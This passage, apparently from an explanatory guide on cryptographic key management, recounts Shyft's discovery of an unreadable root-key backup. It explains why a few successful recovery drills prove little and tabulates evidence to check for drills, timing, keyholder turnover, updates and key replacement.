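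A lost backup can also go unnoticed while routine signing still works. In 2026 the software project Shyft reviewed its recovery process and found that it could no longer read the only recoverable copy of its root key, which was three months old at most. Shyft's *Operational Signing Keys* explains that the everyday keys had continued to work. The project had to create a new root key.

A few successful drills prove little about reliability. A system that fails 22% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 12 monthly drills in a row. The times recorded at each stage are more informative, because they can reveal slower responses from keyholders before any drill fails.

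| What to check | Evidence to ask for | Cause for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Live drills on a test target | Some unannounced drills, including at night, that ended with a halted machine | Drills that finish once keyholders have signed |
| Timing records | Times for every stage and keyholder, including people who didn't answer | Only averages, or only successful drills |
| Keyholder turnover | A current list of keyholders and employers, and records of how the group removed former members | Two keyholders' employers have merged, or someone who left still has a working card or share |
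| Software updates | Versions on every signing machine and receiver, with a test signature after each update | Staff have postponed a security fix because nobody has demonstrated an attack |
| A rehearsed key replacement | A test machine that accepted the new key and then rejected the old one, and a key restored from backup at the second site | A written plan that nobody has tried |
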